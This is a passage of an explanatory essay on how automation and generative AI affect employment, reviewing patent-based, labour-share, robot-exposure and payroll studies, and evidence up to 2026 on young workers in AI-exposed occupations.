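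The Bureau does not report how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues therefore assumed that if 30 per cent of an occupation's titles are new, 30 per cent of its workers hold them. They checked this against the complete records of the 1940 census, which include people's own descriptions of their work. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of workers holding them, but the relationship was weaker than one for one, so the method probably exaggerates the differences between occupations. Many new titles are also specialities within old trades, such as solar electrician.

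The 60 per cent figure shows that a great deal of new work has appeared. However, the Bureau adds titles to the index but seldom removes them, so the figure does not measure how much old work has gone. It therefore cannot show whether new work has kept pace with automation.

The kind of new work changed around 1980. In the four decades before, new job titles appeared in much the same occupations as existing jobs, including factory and clerical work that paid middling wages. Since then they have appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. New work for college graduates shifted from middle-paid jobs to the professions, while new work for people without a college education shifted mostly to low-paid personal and health services. Even if the amount of new work had kept up, a displaced machinist would have found less of it at their old pay.

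### Inventions that help and inventions that replace

To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues sorted every US utility patent issued from 1920 to 2018. They call an invention *augmenting* for an occupation if it improves or extends what the occupation produces, and *automating* if it does what the occupation's workers do. One invention can be both, as with a patent for storing confidential information that they classed as augmenting for computer scientists and automating for billing clerks.

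They sorted the patents by comparing their texts with two descriptions of each occupation. The job titles in the census index stood for what the occupation produces, and a government handbook, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, described what its workers do. A computer program turned each text into a list of numbers representing the meaning of its words, so that texts about related subjects had similar numbers. Patents close to the titles counted as augmenting, and patents close to the duties counted as automating. A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails, for example, was augmenting for the occupation that includes nail technicians, while a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing was automating for mail handlers.

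Growing demand for an occupation's output could attract both inventors and workers, which would make patents appear to create jobs. Autor and colleagues addressed this by using breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble many later ones. Breakthroughs in a field lead to more patents there about twenty years later. If nobody foresaw when the breakthroughs would come, the patents that follow from them give a fairer test of cause and effect. The table gives the estimated effect over a decade of 10 per cent more patents of each kind. The employment figures compare occupations within the same industry.

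| Effect of 10% more patents | 1940–1980 (%) | 1980–2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Augmenting patents, on new job titles | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Automating patents, on new job titles | +1.6* | −1.3* |
| Augmenting patents, on employment | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Automating patents, on employment | −0.28* | −0.51 |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Occupations with many augmenting patents usually have many automating ones too. If both kinds rose by 10 per cent, an occupation's employment would have grown by about 0.24 per cent a decade in the first period and shrunk by about 0.23 per cent in the second. This suggests that the net effect on employment has gone from positive to negative, but the table does not establish it, because each employment estimate differs between the periods by less than one standard error. The simpler estimates, which do not use breakthroughs, are more precise and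 shift in the same direction by two to three standard errors, but they are more open to the problem of growing demand. Autor and colleagues consider their measures too new to settle whether automation has accelerated.

New work also depends on demand. After 1990, occupations exposed to Chinese imports gained fewer new titles, while those that benefited from changes in the population's age structure, such as nursing and waiting at tables, gained more. Trade rather than technology may therefore explain part of the slowdown in new work.

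### How well a patent's words reveal its effect

A patent that shares words with a job description may help the worker or replace them. If a handbook said that nurses lift patients, a patent for a hoist would match it, although the hoist would help nurses without replacing them. The program classed a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat as automating for laundry and dry-cleaning workers. The coat does not do their work, but it reduces the need for it.

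The results give some reason to trust the sorting on average. Although the two kinds of patent tend to affect the same occupations, augmenting patents predict growth in employment and automating patents predict decline. If the automating group were just a noisy version of the augmenting group, both should have predicted change in the same direction. The matching also risked circularity, because an occupation with many new titles has more text for a patent to match. Autor and colleagues therefore removed each decade's new titles before matching the patents, and obtained similar results.

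The method can show which occupations automation affected most and how strongly employment responded, but it is less suited to measuring how much automation there has been. It keeps the closest 15 per cent of matches of each kind in every decade, so it would record about the same proportion of automating matches even if inventors had turned decisively towards replacing workers.

### Displacement and reinstatement before and after 1987

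Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the opposing effects of automation and new tasks on the wage bill, the total amount employers pay workers, in the American private sector. They divided the growth of the wage bill per head of population into several parts. The table gives the main ones as average changes in per cent a year.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect (growth of output per head) | +2.4 | +1.54 |
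| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Total growth of the wage bill per head | +2.5 | +1.33 |

New tasks made up for almost all the work that automation took over before 1987, but only half of it afterwards. In manufacturing, displacement after 1987 reduced the demand for labour by about 1.1 per cent a year, or roughly 30 per cent in total. When American farms mechanised in the nineteenth century, by contrast, jobs moved to industry, which spent a larger share of its income on labour. Labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent between 1850 and 1870, but its share of industrial income rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890.

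Growth in the wage bill slowed by almost 1.2 percentage points between the two periods. Slower output growth accounts for about 0.9 points and the changing balance of tasks for about 0.3. Most of the slowdown came from weak productivity growth, which would be surprising if machines were both spreading fast and saving a lot of money. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that much recent automation has raised productivity only slightly, partly because the American tax system subsidises equipment and taxes employment. They add that slower creation of new tasks would also reduce productivity growth.

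### Measured or inferred

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the displacement and reinstatement effects in the table from the labour share, not from counts of machines or tasks. For each industry, they calculated how the labour share should have changed as wages rose relative to the cost of capital, and attributed the rest of the change to shifts in which tasks people and machines do. They called this remainder displacement if it was negative over five years and reinstatement if it was positive.

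Suppose an industry's labour share falls by 5 per cent over five years, although changes in wages and the cost of capital alone would have raised it by 1 per cent. The method records 6 per cent of displacement and no reinstatement. It would record the same result if machines had reduced the share by 8 per cent and new tasks had raised it by 2 per cent, so both effects could be larger than the estimates.

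For this calculation, Acemoglu and Restrepo took a σ of 0.8 from research on American factories and assumed that labour's productivity relative to capital's grew by 2 per cent a year before 1987 and by 1.46 per cent afterwards. Neither value can be determined from economy-wide figures, but other reasonable values gave similar results. They also calculated that, without any change in tasks, explaining the industries' labour shares would require improvements in technology several times larger than all the productivity growth of the past seven decades.

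That is a good argument that something besides steadily improving machines and workers changed the labour share, but it does not show that automation was the cause. Moving work abroad also lowers an industry's labour share, and Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that higher profit margins or stronger employers could distort their estimates. Their evidence for automation is that the leftover change was more negative in industries with more robots and more routine jobs, and more positive in industries with more new job titles. They therefore infer displacement from the labour share, and separate measures of technology support that inference but do not replace it.

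David Autor and Anna Salomons's 2018 study of 19 countries supports the optimists on jobs, but its findings on the labour share are less encouraging. After 1980, though not in the decades before, industries with faster technical progress paid a smaller share of their income to workers, and other industries did not make up for the loss. Workers as a group could therefore find other jobs and still receive a smaller share of what the economy produced. However, Autor and Salomons measured progress by productivity, which rises with any improvement, not only automation.

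### Robots in local labour markets

Industrial robots allow a more direct test because economists can count them. They work without an operator, and firms can reprogram them for several manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. Between 1993 and 2007 the number of industrial robots in the United States rose fourfold, an increase of about one robot per thousand workers. Car makers owned 38 per cent of them.

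Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American *commuting zones*, areas within which most people both live and work. Because local troubles might have affected both robot purchases and jobs, they did not rely on each area's actual purchases. They estimated its exposure to robots from the industries it had before robots spread and the rate at which those industries adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. For example, if car makers added ten robots per thousand workers and a fifth of an area's workers made cars, its exposure from cars would be two robots per thousand workers.

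Between 1990 and 2007, the share of the population in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages fell by 0.77 per cent in an area with the average increase in robots, relative to an area with no exposure. That is about six jobs lost for each robot. Some of these jobs were in shops, construction and personal services, because people who lost factory work spent less locally.

These are differences between areas, as in the comparison of cities that switched to dial telephones. They leave out the benefits that cheaper cars and higher profits bring to the rest of the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo added these benefits using a model of trade between areas, and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages nationally by about 0.42 per cent and employment by about 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot. With a working-age population of about 200 million, 0.2 points is about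 400,000 jobs. The national estimates depend on the model as well as on the observed differences between areas.

The areas most exposed to robots had not done worse than others between 1970 and 1990, and leaving out the car industry did not remove the effect. Other computer technology and investment in general did not reduce local employment or wages. These results are some of the best evidence that machines which take over tasks affect workers differently from other capital. The main remaining risk is that another shock hit the same industries in Europe and America at the same time, which the controls for imports and offshoring make less likely but cannot rule out.

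The estimates measure changes in employment, so the job losses include those of people who retired early or stopped looking for work as well as the unemployed. Lower pay in the exposed areas did not prevent job losses there over 17 years, although the national loss was small compared with total employment of nearly 150 million.

### How a firm can grow while its industry shrinks

Studies of individual firms often find the opposite. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that those that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and employed about 10 per cent more people. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo also found that French adopters hired more people. Hötte and colleagues concluded from the robot studies they reviewed that new work generally offset the work robots replaced. They thought the new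 work most likely came from making and maintaining the robots.

Firms that gain from robots may do so at their rivals' expense. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people, 100 of them at a firm that buys robots, and each worker initially makes ten units. The robots cut the labour needed per unit by 30 per cent. The firm lowers its price, and its sales rise from 1,000 units to 1,600, which takes 112 workers to make. If the industry's total sales rise by only 2 per cent, the rivals' sales fall from 9,000 units to 8,600 and their employment from 900 to 860.

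The adopter has gained 12 jobs and the industry has lost 28. An economist comparing the adopter with its rivals would find that its employment grew 16 percentage points more than theirs, and might conclude that robots create jobs. In the French data, too, adopters grew at their competitors' expense, and employment fell in industries where more firms adopted robots. The Spanish firms without robots also lost many jobs.

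Growing firms may also be better able to afford robots, so some adopters might have expanded anyway. Studies of a single industry have the opposite weakness, because they miss jobs that cheaper products create elsewhere, as Hötte and colleagues point out. Neither result measures technological unemployment in the whole economy.

### Pay differences since 1980

Automation could also affect pay differences between groups of workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades to a fall in the relative pay of groups that specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

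The wage structure is the pattern of pay across groups, for instance between young men who left school at 18 and women with degrees. The estimate helps to explain which groups fell behind, but not why average pay grew slowly, because it would not capture an equal loss for every group. For their main measure of displaced tasks, Acemoglu and Restrepo start from the falling labour shares of industries and assign these falls to groups according to how much routine work each group did. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) note that large changes in inequality of this kind can accompany modest gains in productivity, as so-so automation would imply.

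### Occupational change has slowed

Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, measured how much the shares of American workers in different occupations changed over more than a century. They found that 1990 to 2017, when personal computers, the internet and most industrial robots spread, was less disruptive than any earlier period back to 1880. If displacement sped up after 1987, one might have expected people to move between occupations faster. In 1880, 41 per cent of workers were in farming, and no later shift out of a single occupation has been as large as the move out of farming.

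This is strong evidence against the idea that computers caused an exceptional upheaval in jobs. It conflicts less with the estimates of displacement, because a clerk whose computer takes over half the work may keep the same job title, and occupational shares would not show the change. New work also draws people into growing occupations, so slower creation of new work would reduce movement between occupations and leave people who need a better job with fewer options.

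The pace of change has picked up recently. The share of employment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose by more than 50 per cent after 2010, mostly in software and computing. Employment in retail sales fell by 25 per cent in a decade, probably because of online shopping. Growth in low-paid service jobs, which had supplied much of the new work for people without degrees, has stalled. Highly paid occupations are now growing while low-paid and middle-paid ones shrink.

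### Weaker bargaining power as the rival explanation

The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank with close ties to trade unions, has long argued that policy explains slow wage growth better than machines do. In May 2026 it called employers' excess power the root cause of workers' problems and said that blaming technology for inequality and unemployment diverts attention from that power (Economic Policy Institute, 2026). In this account, technology mostly affects how fast the economy grows, and laws and institutions determine who receives the gains. The institute's 2024 report, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, lists the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage among the causes.

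Weaker bargaining power among workers would lower the labour share even if machines took over no new tasks, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's method would count the fall as displacement. Weaker bargaining power also fits the low unemployment of recent decades better than automation does, as in Jacobo's model, because cheaper labour gives employers a reason to hire.

Two findings are hard to explain by a loss of workers' bargaining power alone. First, employment and wages both fell in the areas most exposed to robots. Employers who could pay less would have had no obvious reason to cut jobs. Second, automating patents predict falling employment in particular occupations, an estimate that does not use the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo reported in 2021 that market power and the decline of unions played no major role in American wage inequality. But they compared groups of workers, so their method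 would miss a loss of bargaining power that held down nearly everyone's pay.

The two causes can also work together. A strong union might win its members a share of the savings from a new machine, or retraining for those it replaces, where a weak one might not. But bargaining power depends on employers needing workers, and the institute's economists treat the loss of that need as a separate problem. When asked how to prepare for AI that destroyed jobs and devalued labour on an unprecedented scale, they said that its owners would receive the gains and that ownership would have to be redistributed.

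## What employment data show about AI so far

The newest labour-saving technology is generative AI, software that writes text, computer code and analysis on request. Economists usually date its arrival to November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. By mid-2026, payroll records showed no general loss of jobs in the United States, but young people's employment was lagging in the occupations where AI could do the most.

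### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same ADP clients from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of their work a language model could speed up. In their main measure, a task counts fully if OpenAI's GPT-4 could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if GPT-4 would need extra software to do so.

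| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 (%) |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6 |
| All ages, most exposed group of occupations | +4 |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2 |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10 |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11 |

If young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups had kept pace with that in the other three, it would have reached 110 per cent of its 2022 level. It was 89 per cent, 19 per cent lower (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave a shortfall of 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has changed much less than employment.

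A gap of this size barely affects national totals. The two most exposed groups accounted for 57 per cent of the jobs held by 22-to-25-year-olds in 2022, so a difference of 21 percentage points in those groups amounts to about 12 per cent of that age group's jobs. The age group made up less than a tenth of the sample, so the gap is less than 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample.

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. As in English bootmaking, the loss falls mostly on entrants. When an employer decides not to advertise a job, nobody is dismissed or claims benefits, so official statistics don't record the loss directly. California may be a partial exception. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows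 unemployment insurance claims there, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from Hyman's work that employers laid off exposed graduates at a higher rate.

### Slower job searches

Unemployment figures are consistent with slower hiring. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that American unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs at a faster rate.

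AI can explain only part of the fall in the national job-finding rate since mid-2023. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, calculate that workers in occupations less exposed to AI account for about half of the fall. Whatever made it harder for them to find work probably affected more exposed workers too, which would put AI's direct contribution below half.

Two other analyses found no effect on unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June to August 2026, because graduates' unemployment is always highest in summer and 2026 might be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough to matter. The unemployment rate of graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including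 graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no increase in 2026. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reported on 14 October 2026 that it had found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

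Young people can lose access to some occupations without becoming unemployed. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer may be managing a shop, and the survey counts that person as employed. Young women kept working after their cities switched to dial telephones, although the youngest moved into jobs that typically paid less. Unemployment rates by occupation can also miss new graduates, because statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job and some graduates have never had a job. Fairlie and Wu's method counts them, but the national survey they used includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

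### Interest rates, degrees and earlier downturns

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as chatbots were spreading. Many technology firms also cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) cites reports that the Federal Reserve's regional banks collected from local businesses. The reports described AI's effect on employment as limited so far, and one staffing firm said that AI had not been a factor in its larger clients' layoffs.

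Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The table compares employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups of occupations, after adjusting for other differences between them. It covers only firms that ADP has served since 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
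| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap by this test, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

Education matters much more. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. One possible reason for education's effect is that graduates' prospects were already worsening. According to Business Journal Daily, Kaymak has found that young graduates' advantage in finding work over high-school graduates began to shrink after 2000. Another possible reason is that AI does graduates' work especially well, in which case adjusting for education removes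 part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree, which supports the second explanation but is not conclusive.

Young workers in these jobs also fell behind before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used official records from 21 states to compare young and older workers in exposed industries with those in other industries. On this relative measure, young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 per cent from 2022 to the end of 2025. In the same industries, it fell by about 15 per cent after the 2001 recession and 18 per cent after the 2008–09 recession.

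The earlier falls came with recessions that cut exposed jobs for both age groups. The recent fall did not come with such a recession, and older workers' employment in exposed industries held up. Meng and Chen found that the recent fall was also larger than is usual outside downturns. Their results are less stable in a second official source, a household survey with data to September 2026. The relative fall in the survey is 12 per cent in national totals but only 2 per cent when every combination of occupation, state and month is given equal weight.

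A hiring recovery would help to show whether weak hiring or AI is the main reason young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, thought in September that the American labour market was regaining momentum. If these workers catch up once employers start hiring again, weak hiring was probably the main cause; otherwise, AI becomes the more likely one.

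### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether employers have adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured use more directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

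Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed. The change in their earnings and hours since chatbots arrived was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. This held for daily users and for people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

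Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark. If chatbots were responsible, it should have fallen more at workplaces that promoted them, but it did not. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause of the early decline, but it has two weaknesses. About 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots even where employers did nothing to support their use, so the comparison workplaces were not free of AI. Employers may also stop recruiting before they adopt AI, which would affect both groups of workplaces. Axios mentions an American IT services firm that paused its hiring plans while it considered using AI instead.

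Results from American studies of firms that adopt AI are mixed. Meng and Chen cite one in which adopters hired fewer junior staff, and another in which adopting an AI coding assistant was associated with hiring more entry-level software engineers. Several studies identify adopters by their job advertisements, but Humlum and Vestergaard question how well these show who uses the tools.

AI's effect on employment may depend more on how people use it than on how much they use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to its Claude models and whether they hand over the task or work through it with the model. Using these data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over. Where people mostly worked with the model, employment was flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers. This pattern fits the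 distinction between automating and augmenting inventions, and interest rates would not obviously explain it.

### Evidence that ages quickly

The Danish records end in December 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the finding that chatbots had not affected Danish pay by then is weak evidence about the systems that firms were adopting in 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024. By November 2026 the economist Jason Furman had built a system that produced a 65-page economics paper about six hours after receiving a short prompt, although he judged the paper below the standard of a mid-level journal. Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, also estimated that about ten people with AI could do much of the analytical work of the council's roughly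 35 staff.

AI's rapid improvement also raises doubts about whether it caused the early American job losses. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argues that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. If he is right, employers who cut jobs before then were either acting on what they expected AI to do or cutting for other reasons and blaming AI.

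Exposure measures also become outdated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main measure rates occupations by what GPT-4 could do in 2023. As newer models become able to do the work of occupations that it rated as safe, employers may cut hiring there too. The gap between exposed and unexposed occupations could then narrow even while AI's total effect grows.

Effects should appear soonest where customers can switch quickly, as on websites where clients hire freelancers for single jobs. A client there can change supplier with the next order, while a company with salaried writers has to reorganise first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on these sites for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, has fallen by 20 to 50 per cent, while demand for AI-related work has grown. Some clients may still be paying people to do the writing, for instance by having their own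 staff do it with a chatbot.

### What economists expect

Economists who accept these figures still disagree about what will follow. Anton Korinek, whose model with Donghyun Suh ties wages to the complexity of human work, argues that labour has been valuable because production needed people and their number was limited. If computers can do whatever a worker does, firms can expand by adding computers, so labour is no longer scarce and wages fall towards the cost of the computing that replaces it. On this view, a calm labour market in 2026 is little reassurance, because wages can keep rising until machines can do the most complex work.

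David Autor argues that AI could let people with less training do work that now needs a specialist. Some Danish evidence fits this argument, since chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users, and those who changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But people often change occupation for better pay, so chatbots may not have caused the gain, and too few people changed to raise average earnings. Wider access to expertise can also lower its price, as Autor and Thompson found for inventory clerks after computers took over the skilled part of their work.

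A third group expects tasks to disappear well before jobs do. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu make this case in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026), according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, but radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, they compare findings with patients' histories and take responsibility for reports. An ageing population has also raised demand for scans, so the shortage is not evidence that AI created work for radiologists.

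This argument is a better reason to expect occupations to survive than to expect them to employ as many people. If AI takes over half the tasks in each of ten jobs, an employer may be able to combine the remaining tasks into five jobs. Furman's estimate for the council similarly implies that it would still employ economists, but fewer of them.

Forecasts of AI's effect on employment vary widely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. The model in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, has several possible long-run outcomes. Employment is 23 per cent lower in one and almost unaffected in another.

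On 13 July 2026, Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, released a four-sentence open letter with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), they wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They named "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and large gains in living standards as an opportunity, and called for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. They warned about the next ten years and did not forecast job losses, so the letter is compatible with the lab's finding of no widespread displacement so far.

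### Whether this time is different

Much of the earlier pattern has recurred. Employers have cut hiring before dismissing staff, and young people have borne most of the loss. New tasks have also appeared. In the Danish survey, about 17 per cent of chatbot users whose employers supported chatbot use had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 8 per cent of those whose employers did nothing to support it. The new tasks included checking AI's output and fitting it into existing work.

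Past machines, however, took over particular tasks and left workers many others to move to, as when young women became typists or waitresses instead of telephone operators. AI can now write software, prepare accounts, answer customers and draft legal documents, so it may also be changing the next occupation an office worker moves to. In the ADP records, the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI accounted for more than half of young workers' jobs. AI will not necessarily replace workers in exposed occupations, but it could affect many of their usual alternatives at once.

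AI may also learn new tasks faster than earlier machines could. This matters because in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new work restores the demand for labour only if people do it better than machines when it first appears. A power loom could not learn to keep the mill's books, but an AI model that already reads and writes may be able to check another model's output soon after that becomes a job.

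Forecasts based on past averages assume that AI will affect employment as earlier technologies did. Even if it does, the record contains few cases. Suppose there have been five great waves of machinery, and the economy absorbed the displaced workers each time. If each wave had a 45 per cent chance of causing lasting mass unemployment, five good outcomes in a row would still occur about one time in twenty (0.55^5 = 0.05). Two centuries of annual figures add little, because most of the years belong to the same few waves. The shared features of those waves matter more than their number, and in all of them people could still do many things that machines could not.

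Past experience is a better guide to the next few years than to later ones, while firms are still reorganising and AI does only part of most jobs. It suggests that employment will fall among new entrants and in particular occupations while national unemployment changes little, and figures to mid-2026 roughly fit this pattern. AI could shorten this period of reorganisation, because firms can adopt new software without waiting for new machinery.

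In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Sceptics can point to this and many other failed predictions, but Simon's failed because the machines did not arrive, so it is not evidence of what would happen to workers if they did.
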